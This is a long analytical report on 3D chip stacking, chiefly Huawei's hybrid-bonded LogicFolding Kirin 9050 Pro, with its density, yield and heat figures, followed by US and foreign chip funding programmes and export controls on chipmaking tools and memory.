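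Another group used indium oxide. *200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors* (2026) reports working transistors and memory devices stacked on full 200 mm silicon wafers, and a design for a four-layer language-model accelerator. The accelerator's gains in speed and efficiency are projections that, according to the paper, need to be confirmed by larger hardware tests.

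Newer factories can use these methods too. TSMC has built a small block of DRAM, the ordinary type of main memory, entirely within the metal layers of a chip and below 400 °C. SemiAnalysis reports a density of 63.7 megabits per square millimetre, less than twice that of the fast memory already used on processors. One such layer over an 800 mm² die would hold about 6.4 gigabytes, so a 120-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter, which takes up 60 gigabytes, would need more than nine layers. The work is at an early stage, but if TSMC can make it practical, leading-edge chips will also gain wide access to memory, and the 90 nm chip in the example above will have to compete with the chip in the table's last row.

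## Bonding finished wafers together

Hybrid bonding avoids the temperature limit of monolithic stacking. The factory finishes two wafers separately, each with ordinary silicon transistors, and then joins them copper pad to copper pad. The connections are sparser than in a monolithic stack, but both layers can use fast transistors, and the method is already in mass production. Huawei has sold phones with a processor made this way since September 2026. By Huawei's count, the chip fits 54 percent more transistors into a given footprint than its predecessor, but it uses about twice as much silicon. Huawei does not plan to stack logic this way in an AI accelerator until about 2030.

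### How two wafers become one chip

The factory covers each finished wafer with a layer of oxide, an insulator, and embeds copper pads in it to connect to the wiring below. It polishes the surface almost perfectly flat, leaving the copper a few nanometres lower than the oxide, then treats the oxide with plasma to make it reactive. A machine turns one wafer upside down, aligns it with the other and presses the two together at room temperature so that the oxide surfaces stick. The factory then heats the pair, usually to 200–400 °C. The copper expands more than the oxide, so the facing pads meet and fuse.

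The outer sides of the stack are now bare silicon, so the factory grinds one of them thin and etches holes through it. Copper in these holes forms through-silicon vias (TSVs), which bring power and signals in from the package. Finally, the factory cuts the bonded wafers into chips. Dust is a constant danger during bonding because one particle can hold the wafers apart over an area much larger than itself.

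### Why spacing decides what designers can split

If connections are p millimetres apart, a square millimetre has room for 1/p² of them. The table shows how many transistors share each connection at the density of SMIC's N+3 process.

| Spacing | Connections per mm² | Transistors per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 40 μm (typical solder bumps) | 625 | 181,000 |
| 10 μm | 10,000 | 11,300 |
| 1.5 μm (Huawei's 2026 phone chip) | 444,000 | 254 |
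| 1 μm (Huawei's 2027 test chips) | 1,000,000 | 113 |
| 0.72 μm (planned within three years) | 1,930,000 | 59 |

At 10 μm, designers can move a whole block, such as a cache, to the other layer and connect it with a few thousand wires. They cannot split the logic inside the block, because far too many wires would have to cross. At 1.5 μm there is one connection for every 60 or so simple gates, which is enough to divide selected slow paths between the layers. Only 10 to 15 percent of the phone chip's roughly 50 million bonds carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), so in practice there are fewer signal connections per gate.

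Tingbo He of Huawei expresses the requirement as a "gear ratio", the spacing of the bonds divided by the spacing of the top metal wires. Huawei's wires are 720 nm apart, so the ratio is about 2.1. When the ratio is high, wires have to run sideways to reach a free pad, which cancels some of the benefit. *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 经济观察报, reports two thresholds from a July revision of the paper. Below a ratio of about 3, designers can optimise small groups of circuits across the two layers. Near 1, they can treat the other wafer almost as another layer of wiring. Even then, splitting a path helps only if the shorter wires save more time than the vertical connection adds.

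### The area and the edge of a die

Designers can bond logic to logic, which fits more arithmetic into a given footprint, or memory to logic, which gives the arithmetic units faster access to data. Huawei's case for the second rests on the mismatch between a die's area and its edges. A square die with sides of length N has an arithmetic capacity of aN², where a depends on the process and the design. Its memory bandwidth is 4bN, where b is the bandwidth per millimetre of edge. The bandwidth available for each unit of arithmetic is therefore

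4bN / aN² = 4b / (aN).

Doubling the width of the die halves this ratio. Adding a second layer of logic also halves it, because the arithmetic doubles and the edges stay the same. If memory sits on the face of the die, its bandwidth is cN², so the ratio is c/a at any size.

If bonds were spaced 1.5 μm apart across the face of an 800 mm² die and a tenth of them carried data, the die would have about 36 million signal connections. At a billion bits a second each, they would carry over 500 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. But moving that much data would use 1.8 kilowatts, even at 0.05 picojoules per bit. Power and the speed of the memory itself would therefore limit bandwidth long before the number of connections did.

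More on-chip memory eases the geometric limit, because it lets a chip reuse each number more often when multiplying large matrices. If that memory grows with the area of the die, the traffic the multiplication needs grows only with N, and the edges can carry it. The mismatch matters most when a chip generates text for few users and reuses little data. The value of b can also rise. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia raised memory bandwidth from 8 terabytes a second on Blackwell to 22 on Rubin, although both use dies close to the maximum printable size.

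### LogicFolding

In a May 2026 paper, Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, proposed "tau scaling" as a successor to Moore's law. Tau (τ) is the time a transistor, a circuit, a chip or a whole computer system takes to do its work. Under the proposal, tau is divided by a factor α in each generation, so that τₙ₊₁ = τₙ/α. The paper gives α as about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 for AI systems. ZeR0 (2026) noted in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* that the first version attributed these values to production experience, but the July revision presents them as expectations for the next ten years. The values are therefore targets, and tau scaling is closer to a design philosophy than to a law.

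LogicFolding is the part Huawei has built. It divides circuits between two bonded layers so that signals travel up or down instead of across the chip. Shorter wires hold less charge and need fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that refresh a signal along the way. In one block, Huawei cut clock buffers from 43,600 to 19,000. Typical wires in a processor core became about 20 percent shorter, and some wires on the slowest paths became up to 70 percent shorter.

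The paper compares the first folded phone chip, called Kirin 2026 during development and sold as the Kirin 9050 Pro, with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro. Tingbo He says the process node did not change.

| Measure | Kirin 9030 Pro (flat) | Kirin 2026 (folded) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, by Huawei's formula | 155 MTr/mm² | 238 MTr/mm² |
| Top clock speed of the fastest core | 2.75 GHz | 3.1 GHz, or 13% higher |
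| Power efficiency of the fastest core | baseline | 41% better |

### What the teardowns found

The chip went on sale in the Mate XT 2 phone, which Huawei launched on 7 September (Li and Ma, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026). Photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of 120.65 mm² each (IT之家, *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*, 2026). The flat Kirin 9030S measured 122 mm², so the new chip has almost the same footprint but about twice the silicon area.

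The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits and uses the N+3 process, while the lower die holds caches, input/output and clock circuits and uses the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. If the teardown is right, half of the silicon moved to an older node.

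The fastest core, for example, has most of its execution units on the upper die and its caches directly below the units that load and store data. The graphics processor, the AI unit (NPU) and the modem also extend over both dies. Huawei has therefore split blocks between layers, mostly by separating logic from cache. This makes the chip closer to a memory-on-logic design than the name LogicFolding suggests. It resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, which bonds extra cache to a processor, but has far more connections. The American chip designer Qualcomm reportedly plans to license patents behind LogicFolding (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*).

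### The density figures

Huawei calculates density as

density = 2 / (gate spacing × cell height).

For N+3, with gates 57 nm apart and cells 228 nm high, Huawei's formula gives 153.9 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the 155 million in the paper. The formula assumes two transistors at every gate position, but real cells have gaps between them and leave some positions unused. The usual industry measure accounts for this by averaging typical cells. By that measure, N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, according to 虎嗅's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the teardown by Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei's formula therefore inflates density by 35.7 percent (153.9/113.4 = 1.357), the figure critics give.

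Dividing by 1.357 reduces 155 to about 114 and 238 to about 175. The gain is still 54 percent, because the formula inflates both numbers by the same factor, but the comparison with other companies changes. A density of 238 would exceed the 224 of TSMC's N3P, while 175 is between the densities of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes.

Both figures divide the number of transistors in two layers by the area of one. The layers average only about 88 million transistors per square millimetre each, compared with 114 million on the flat chip. One participant in a SemiWiki discussion pointed out that stacking does not double the useful transistor count because connections and other overheads take up space. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 TSVs, which, with the empty zones around them, use 8 percent of the lower die. That die's older process would also reduce the average.

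The main economic difference between folding and shrinking is that a denser process puts more transistors on each wafer, while folding needs more wafers. By these figures, Huawei processes about 30 percent more silicon per transistor than it did for the flat chip, and it also has to pay for the bonding.

Huawei's own numbers also conflict. At the Mate 90 launch in October, it gave the density as 238 million but the gain as only 28 percent, according to 张 (2026), *华为发布Mate90系列手机，全系搭载旗舰韬芯片*. That would imply a density of 186 million for the flat chip, not 155 million. Two weeks later, the company again gave the gain as 53.5 percent, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*.

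Huawei's long-term target is 400 MTr/mm² in 2031, which it describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two full layers at today's density of 155 would reach only 310, so Huawei needs a third layer, denser cells or both. The target is equivalent to 295 MTr/mm² by the usual measure, which the best stacked chips already exceed, according to the SemiAnalysis summary.

### Speed and power

A user cannot get the full gains in speed and power at the same time, because Huawei measured them at different voltages. It measured the 13 percent higher clock speed at 1.1 volts. For the power test, engineers lowered the voltage to 0.9 volts, and the folded core matched the flat one's performance while using 41 percent less power. That is 1.69 times as much work per watt (1/0.59). The first version of the paper understated this result as "41% better power efficiency", and the July revision changed the wording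 to 41 percent lower power at equal performance.

Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 1.1 to 0.9 volts cuts it by 33 percent. At equal performance the clock is also 9 percent lower, according to 李 in *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*, which brings the reduction to 39 percent. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from the lower voltage and clock speed. Folding helps mainly by giving signals more time than they need, which lets engineers lower the voltage. But to match the same performance at a lower clock speed, the core must do more work per cycle, so other design changes probably contribute too. A separate method of adjusting clock timing after manufacture raised performance by more than 5 percent on its own.

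The NPU shows the largest gain. It performs the same 29 trillion operations a second with 66 percent less power, at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. The lower voltage alone would save 58 percent. The NPU runs at 37 percent of the old clock speed, so it has to do 2.7 times as much work per clock cycle. Huawei replaced one large and two small AI cores with four large ones, according to an interview in 上海证券报's *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读*. A flat chip with a bigger NPU could save much of the same power, but it would take up more room in the phone.

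Huawei reports that the whole chip has 25 percent higher processor performance and 40 percent higher graphics performance than the previous model, and attributes the gains to both folding and new architectures. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three. That is a substantial gain for one generation without better lithography, but these figures don't separate the effect of folding from that of the new architectures.

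### The yield of a stack

A two-layer chip works only if both dies work. If a factory bonds wafers without choosing which dies meet, the yield of the stack is

Y = exp(−D·A) × exp(−D·A) = exp(−2·D·A),

where D is the defect density and A is the area of each layer. This is the same as the yield of a single flat die with the combined area. A company that folds an existing 400 mm² design into two layers of 200 mm² therefore loses nothing except to bonding failures. It loses a lot when it keeps the footprint and adds a second full layer.

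The table uses the defect density from the earlier example, in which a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70 percent.

| Area of each layer | Yield of one die | Yield of untested pairs | Dies used per good stack, untested | Dies used per good stack, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 129 | 16 |

The last column assumes that the factory bonds only tested, working dies and that no bond fails. At the $17,000 wafer price used earlier, the silicon in a good stack of 800 mm² dies would cost about $4,300 with testing and $34,000 without it. As with chiplets, testing keeps good dies from being bonded to bad ones, but it does not improve the yield of the dies themselves.

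Huawei, however, bonds whole wafers, so each die is joined to whichever die lies opposite it. The Kirin's two dies are the same size, which fits this method. Machines can align two wafers once and join hundreds of pairs of dies at once. Placing tested dies one by one is slower and makes connections 1.5 μm apart harder to align. At the example's defect density, about 53 percent of pairs the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro would work. The real figure may be higher, because the lower die uses an older process and is largely cache, in which spare memory cells can replace faulty ones.

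Bonding can add failures. Tingbo He gives a failure rate below 100 per million for TSVs. At that rate, a chip with 80,000 TSVs could have up to eight bad ones, so almost every chip could need a repair. Spare TSVs fix 99.9 percent of the failures, which leaves less than 1 percent of chips faulty. The paper's claim of a yield near 100 percent "with smart redundancy" appears to refer to these connections, not to finished chips.

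Huawei has not published the yield of finished chips. IT之家 cites an analyst who thinks the yield of the packaged chip may still be low. Huawei uses the folded chip only in its most expensive phones, but this is weak evidence of low yield because high-end products often get the best processor anyway. Yield was also one of the problems that doomed Intel's Lakefield, an earlier stacked processor, according to Caixin Global (2026).

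### Heat

Critics mainly objected that packing more transistors into the same area would make the chip overheat. In September, Tingbo He (2026) responded in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* with measurements from Kirin 2026. Every block that Huawei reported used less power at equal performance. But cooling depends on power per square millimetre, and the results on that measure are mixed. The table compares each folded block with its flat predecessor. The change in the NPU's footprint follows from the two power figures.

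| Block | Power | Footprint | Power per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | −66% | +26% | −73% |
| Fastest processor core | −41% | −37.5% | −5.6% |
| Signal processor (DSP) | −25% | −40% | +24% |

Huawei says it has fixed the DSP in Kirin 2027, cutting its power by 47 percent and bringing its power per square millimetre below that of the flat version.

These measurements answer the objection only if designers use the saved time to reduce power. At equal performance, the fastest core runs at about 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts. Running it at 3.1 GHz and 1.1 volts would multiply its switching power by about 1.85. It would then use 9 percent more power than the flat core while occupying 62.5 percent of the flat core's area, so its power per square millimetre would be about 75 percent higher. Tingbo He agrees in principle, warning that designers who use all the saved time for speed may increase power use.

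Layout also helps control heat. According to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026), Huawei avoided folding high-power circuits and put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily. Engineers can do this when they fold only part of a phone chip. An accelerator consists mostly of arithmetic units that are busy at the same time, so it has fewer cool areas to put above or below the hot ones. 财联社's *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026) notes that removing heat from the lower layer remains a problem.

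Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, which over 120 mm² is about 0.08 watts per square millimetre. Nvidia's B300 draws 1,400 watts, and its two logic dies cover roughly 1,600 mm². Even if the memory and other parts took a third of that power, the logic would produce about seven times as much heat per square millimetre as the phone chip, without a second layer stacked on it.

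### Power delivery and design tools

The current for the upper die has to pass through the lower one. A 10-watt chip at 0.9 volts needs about 11 amperes, while a 1,000-watt accelerator at the same voltage needs 1,100. If each of its layers covered 800 mm², the accelerator would need 15 times as much current per square millimetre as the phone chip. TSVs already take up 8 percent of the phone chip's lower die, so adding more would leave little room for circuits. Engineers can instead push more current through each TSV, or bring power in at a higher voltage and convert it close to the transistors. Huawei's plan for accelerators includes voltage regulators inside the stack and power wiring on the back of the silicon.

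Software is another obstacle, because ordinary EDA tools place cells on a plane and check timing within one die. For full-scale LogicFolding, a tool has to assign each cell to a layer, place the cells in both layers together and avoid the zones around the TSVs. It also has to check signals that cross between wafers. The wafers may come from different batches, and one may have faster transistors than the other. Checking slow, typical and fast transistors means three cases for a flat chip, but nine combinations for two independent wafers.

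Huawei has preliminary tools of its own, and Tingbo He calls an open 3D toolchain the most important investment of the next decade. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026), TechInsights also questions whether EDA software is ready. So far Huawei has folded selected paths in a phone chip, and it expects the processor cores to need three to five more years of work on design, tools and testing.

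### Stacking memory on 14 nm logic

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed a version for much older processes in November 2025. Wei would bond 14 nm logic to 18 nm DRAM and expected such a chip to perform 120 trillion operations a second at 60 watts. Wei showed no chip and did not state how many bits the numbers would have. The answer makes a large difference:

| If the operations use | Compared with | Work per watt relative to Nvidia | Chips needed to match one Nvidia chip |
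|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | H100 | 1.4× | 8 |
| 8 bits | H100 | 0.7× | 16 |
| 4 bits | B300 | 0.2× | 113 |

The target looks optimistic if it refers to 16-bit operations. At 60 watts, each operation could use at most half a picojoule. If a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules on a process like the H100's, the energy ratios given earlier imply almost 0.5 at 14 nm, which would leave almost nothing for fetching data. The target would be much easier to reach with 8-bit numbers. Even then, the strongest argument for the chip would be its memory bandwidth, because DRAM bonded to the face of the logic could supply data quickly to a single user.

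The Kirin 9050 Pro is a working chip with memory bonded to logic, but it does not test Wei's proposal because it uses newer processes and its lower layer holds fast cache, not the DRAM needed to store a large model. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its flash memory, which gives China useful manufacturing experience, but flash runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects.

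### Stacking at the leading edge

Companies with access to newer processes can also stack dies. AMD's MI455X already puts 2 nm compute dies on 3 nm base dies. Nenni's *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim* reports that Jensen Huang called LogicFolding a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking for nearly a decade. Huang sells chips made by TSMC and competes with Huawei, but AMD's product supports his point.

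Nvidia's Feynman accelerator, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's A16, a 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI assumes both layers are logic on A16, which would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Nvidia may instead choose an older process for one layer, but an A16 die stacked on an N3P die would still give about 470 million.

Huawei's Ascend 970, expected the same year as Feynman and made on SMIC's N+4, will have a single layer with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. The first folded Ascend, the 990, should follow around 2030, about two years after Feynman. Two perfectly filled layers of N+4 would give it at most about 275 million per square millimetre, a little over half of Feynman's density.

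## Public programmes and export rules

Governments pay for chip research, shared facilities and factories, and decide which tools and parts companies may export. US programmes have produced useful design software and new manufacturing processes, but the largest research programme has barely started. By mid-2026 the government had spent about 5 percent of the $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research in 2022. Export rules have probably affected AI hardware more than public funding has. They hold down China's output of AI chips and give Chinese companies a strong reason to stack circuits made on older nodes.

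### The case for public money

A company that develops a design tool or process for the whole industry pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, and it may wait years for a return. Suppose the work pays off after ten years and investors expect 15 percent a year. Each dollar spent must then return about $4 to the company. If the company can keep only a quarter of the benefit, each dollar must produce about $16 of benefit across the industry before the company will fund the work. A government that counts everyone's benefit and expects 3 percent a year needs only about $1.34 for each dollar spent.

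Bill Chappell of DARPA made a similar argument to IEEE Spectrum in 2018. He said industry was very good at solving immediate problems but rarely looked as far ahead as 2025 to 2030, and that companies did not always do what was best for the industry as a whole. For example, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor took part in DARPA's work on circuit generators, but the method was not critical to their own plans at first. In MIT Technology Review's *DARPA has an ambitious $1.5 billion plan to reinvent electronics* (2018), Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University said that large companies had lost their appetite for joint research as their chips became more specialised. She thought US public support was at least ten times too small.

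Sceptics reply that industry would have done the useful part anyway. Chappell acknowledged that 3DSoC, the programme for monolithic stacking, overlapped with commercial research, but called it probably the biggest effort to make the approach real. Chiplets support the sceptics better. AMD began selling its four-die server processor in 2017, the year DARPA's chiplet programme started, and most of the industry later adopted UCIe instead of the interface DARPA had chosen. SkyWater's nanotube process is evidence against the sceptics, since no leading foundry offers one, but nobody sells a product made with it. Public money seems to have made the most difference where the commercial value is still unproven, so its benefit is hard to measure.

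### The Electronics Resurgence Initiative

DARPA launched the Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI) in 2017 and chose the first teams for its new programmes in 2018. It planned to spend $1.5 billion over five years, which MIT Technology Review put at about four times its usual annual spending on hardware. ERI combined existing programmes, such as the one for chiplets, with new ones, including IDEA, POSH and 3DSoC. For each programme, DARPA sets a target that looks barely possible, lets university and company teams compete for research contracts, and ends the programme after a few years.

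C4ISRNET's *How DARPA is tackling long-term microelectronics challenges* reports at least 50 programmes under the Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI). Mark Rosker, who ran DARPA's electronics office in 2023, named PIPES as one of the programmes with the most impact. PIPES replaces some of the electrical links between chips with optical ones, which can carry more data. Rosker said it was already changing how companies such as Intel and Xilinx thought about building chips, but gave no figures.

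ERI fell short of its targets. Its layout tools meet the 24-hour goal only for small designs, and nobody has shown the 50-fold gain that 3DSoC aimed for. But DARPA deliberately chooses hard targets, so a missed target does not mean wasted money. A fairer test is whether anyone uses the results. By that standard, OpenROAD is a success for research and education, but it has not changed how companies design accelerators.

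A second phase, ERI 2.0, emphasises manufacturing and electronics that can survive extreme conditions. In 2023 DARPA planned to spend $3 billion on it over five years.

### The packaging centre in Texas

The centrepiece of ERI 2.0 is Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing (NGMM), which is building a national centre for stacking chips made of different materials. DARPA chose the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium supported by the University of Texas at Austin, to run it. According to *TIE NGMM Center Overview* (LaBrake, 2025), DARPA is paying $840 million and the state of Texas has invested $606 million. The total is about a twentieth of what a leading-edge factory costs.

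The money pays for a prototyping factory, which UT Austin's *UT Awarded $840M To Build Microelectronics Manufacturing Center, Advance U.S. Semiconductor Industry* describes as a national open-access facility. It has 84,000 square feet (7,800 m²) of cleanroom on two sites and will make many different products in small numbers. The military and start-ups need such orders, but large packaging companies have little interest in them. Customers will be able to join research projects, share development costs or pay only for manufacturing. The centre is supposed to support itself after the programme ends in July 2029.

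In October 2025, Sreenivasan expected the cleanroom to be renovated and key equipment installed by January 2026 (*TNC Technology Roadmap Update*, 2025). The centre has since given companies an early assembly design kit, which does for stacked chips what a PDK does for a single process. According to DARPA's *Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing*, the separate manufacturing steps, including wafer-to-wafer bonding, die-to-wafer bonding and through-silicon vias, are due for release between the second quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. The silicon processes should mature in the second half of 2027, and some processes that combine silicon with other materials will come later.

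A designer can therefore start work now but cannot yet order a finished stack made with a mature process. A DARPA chart in LaBrake's slides shows stacked chips reaching up to 100 times the performance of a flat chip. Given how 3DSoC turned out, that figure is best treated as a goal. The centre is basing its development on a phased-array radio, an infrared image sensor and a power converter. AI hardware is also a planned use, but a factory for small orders will not add much to the supply of accelerators. It could help a small company build and test a stacked design before paying for volume production elsewhere.

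### What happened to the CHIPS Act's research money

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, far more money than DARPA had. The research money was meant to pay for a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a packaging programme and other work. The Biden administration set up a nonprofit company, Natcast, to run the NSTC. The Department of Commerce awarded Natcast up to $6.3 billion for this under a long-term agreement, and its awards to the company totalled $7.4 billion.

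Natcast aimed to fill the gap between university laboratories and companies' production lines. It signed up 200 companies and academic institutions and planned three facilities: a centre for EUV research in New York, a prototyping and packaging plant in Arizona, and a design centre in California. The design centre would have come closest to providing the shared design tools that small companies lack, because it would have given members access to secure cloud services.

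None of the three will go ahead under Natcast. On 25 August 2025, the Commerce Secretary told Natcast in a letter that the previous administration had set it up in violation of federal law (Lutnick, 2025). The Justice Department reasoned that Natcast acted as a government agency without a law authorising it to. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) notes that the department had earlier advised informally that the plan was legal. Natcast laid off its staff and closed.

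GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, found that Commerce had cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion. It had spent $506.8 million of the $11 billion by mid-July 2026:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research inside government agencies | $347.3 million |
| Administration | $79.2 million |
| Costs of a cancelled award (Natcast) | $64.1 million |
| Payments to other award holders | $16.1 million |

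Award holders outside government had therefore received about 0.15 percent of the appropriation, not counting the closing costs. GAO concluded that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning by changing its approach. Commerce released a new charter for the NSTC in April 2026 and intends to run the centre itself. A month later it had not discussed the plan with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, which the charter lists as members. Commerce also cancelled or paused its packaging awards, which included $100 million each for Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University.

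Commerce now invites companies to propose projects of at least $10 million and often asks for shares in return, an approach officials described to applicants as closer to venture capital. Two former Commerce officials told Zhang they expected the money to speed up products at private companies instead of paying for risky long-term research. Another was less sure which was better, and said it depended on whether the government wanted quick results or an institution that would last for decades. The model for such an institution is imec in Belgium, which began in 1984 with only public money and by 2024 received 75 percent of its budget from industry. Natcast lasted about two years, so nobody knows whether it could have followed the same path.

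The new awards cover a wide range of technology. GAO lists $150 million for xLight, which is developing a new light source for EUV machines, $500 million for SandboxAQ to use AI to search for materials, and about $2 billion in preliminary awards for quantum computing. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) reports a final award in November of up to $100 million for a quantum-computing company. In October, four companies received final awards for work on power semiconductors and materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

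The awards closest to AI chips came in July 2026, when Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists photonics, computing architectures, advanced packaging, substrates, materials and memory, but not design software. Jamison's *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (2026) reports that GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million of this for optical links built into a chip's package, the kind of technology PIPES had worked on. The government would take a stake in every company, according to Global Trade Alert's *CHIPS Act funding for seven compute supply chain companies* (2026). These stakes may earn taxpayers a return, but they suit a company with a product better than a free tool or an open standard, which earns its developer little. The case for public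 money is strongest for such shared tools.

### Factories, including mature ones

The factory programme has moved faster. By July 2026, Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, 33 of which make chips, across leading-edge, current and mature nodes. Companies normally receive the money in stages as they build the factory, install equipment and reach a minimum level of production.

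By April 2026, the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, of which Intel received $7.9 billion, or 60 percent. In August 2025, the department removed Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for a 9.9 percent stake in the company. It agreed to treat Intel's projects as complete once Intel had spent as much as the award, which Intel had already done, so the award can no longer influence what Intel builds. The other companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their contractual due dates.

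It is harder to establish whether companies would have built the factories anyway. GAO lists the need for public money as a selection criterion in the call for materials and equipment projects, but not in the earlier call for chip factories. Texas Instruments, which makes chips on mature nodes, plans to invest more than $60 billion in seven US factories, according to its *The future starts with the first*. Its CHIPS award is worth up to $1.6 billion, less than 3 percent of that sum. A tax credit, originally 25 percent of the investment, probably influences such decisions more than the awards do.

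The first products from the company's new factory in Sherman, Texas, include analog chips that control power, some of them for data centres. Accelerators need such chips, so mature-node factories support AI hardware, but they do not make the accelerators themselves, and a subsidy for a 45 nm analog line does not bring it closer to making them.

### Design support in other countries

Other governments put more emphasis on helping companies design chips, but their budgets differ enormously.

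| Government | Money | How it works | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €3.3 billion of EU money for research and shared facilities, to be matched by member states | A cloud design platform for small companies, plus pilot production lines | Team started on the platform in 2025 |
| India | Up to 150 million rupees (about $1.7 million) per design project, plus payments linked to sales | Refunds up to half of design costs and provides shared EDA tools | More than a dozen tape-outs by early 2026 |
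| Japan | Over ¥1.7 trillion for the foundry Rapidus by 2025; up to ¥45 billion for a research centre that includes chip design | Pays for a 2 nm factory and for designs that could use it | Working 2 nm test transistors in July 2025 |
| China | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in the third national chip fund, set up in 2024 | Buys shares in chipmakers, toolmakers and EDA companies | Growing domestic production, but the fund's own effect is unclear |

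Europe's platform comes closest to what Natcast's design centre would have been. A consortium led by imec is setting it up to give start-ups access to EDA tools, licensed blocks, PDKs and advice. This should reduce the cost of setting up a design team, but start-ups will still pay for most of their engineers, masks and software. The EU's auditors warned in 2025 that Europe was very unlikely to reach its target of 20 percent of the world chip market by 2030.

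India has the clearest policy for lowering design costs. At the mask prices given earlier, the maximum refund of about $1.7 million would cover three quarters of a mask set at 28 nm but less than a fifth of one at 7 nm. That can be enough to make a sensor or simple processor viable, but not a data-centre accelerator. Sales would be a better measure of success than tape-outs, which show only that a company finished a design.

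Japan ties its support for chip design to Rapidus's factory. The Japanese research centre LSTC is working with the chip company Tenstorrent on a 2 nm AI chip for small devices, which could become an early product for the factory. This approach reduces the risk that the factory will lack orders, but it moves Japan towards the most expensive node and does little for designers who cannot afford it.

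China supports nearly every step of the chip supply chain. Earlier phases of its national fund invested in SMIC, the flash maker YMTC and the EDA company Empyrean. In 2025 a vehicle of the fund's third phase agreed to invest up to 450 million yuan in a bonding-equipment subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech. China has also built many mature-node factories. According to Pillsbury, the US government investigated Chinese support for the chip industry and found that it could impose penalties, but deferred action.

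### What the export rules cover

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) expanded the rules on tools and gives their purpose as limiting China's military modernisation. The United States depends on its allies to restrict these tools, because the Dutch company ASML makes all EUV machines and Japanese companies make many other essential tools.

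TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* summarises the Dutch and Japanese rules. The Netherlands bars ASML from selling EUV machines to China and requires licences for its more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. These limits are why SMIC uses quadruple patterning on N+3. They also mean that older nodes, previously a cheap option, are now the only option for Chinese accelerator designers who need large volumes.

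The US later extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half would use slower memory that is not HBM, 29 percent would use the stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025, 5 percent would use newly smuggled HBM, and only 16 percent would use HBM made in China. The controls therefore have little effect on Huawei's output while the stockpile lasts, but should have much more once it runs out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026.

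Controls on EDA software lasted a much shorter time. In late May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement. A few weeks without support or new licences can delay a tape-out, but engineers can often keep using software they already have. A longer ban would have been more serious, since a new PDK often requires new versions of the tools. A narrower US rule from 2022 still covers software for designing the gate-all-around transistors used at 2 nm. It has little effect on designers who can only use SMIC's finned transistors.

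### Tools for stacking

China can still import most of the equipment needed to bond wafers. Epoch AI's list of the steps shows where it would run into difficulty:

| Step | Controlled? |
|---|---|
| Bonding two whole wafers | No |
| Bonding tested dies onto a wafer | No |
| Holding wafers on temporary carriers and aligning them | No |
| Cutting wafers into dies | No |
| Inspecting the bond and checking alignment | No |
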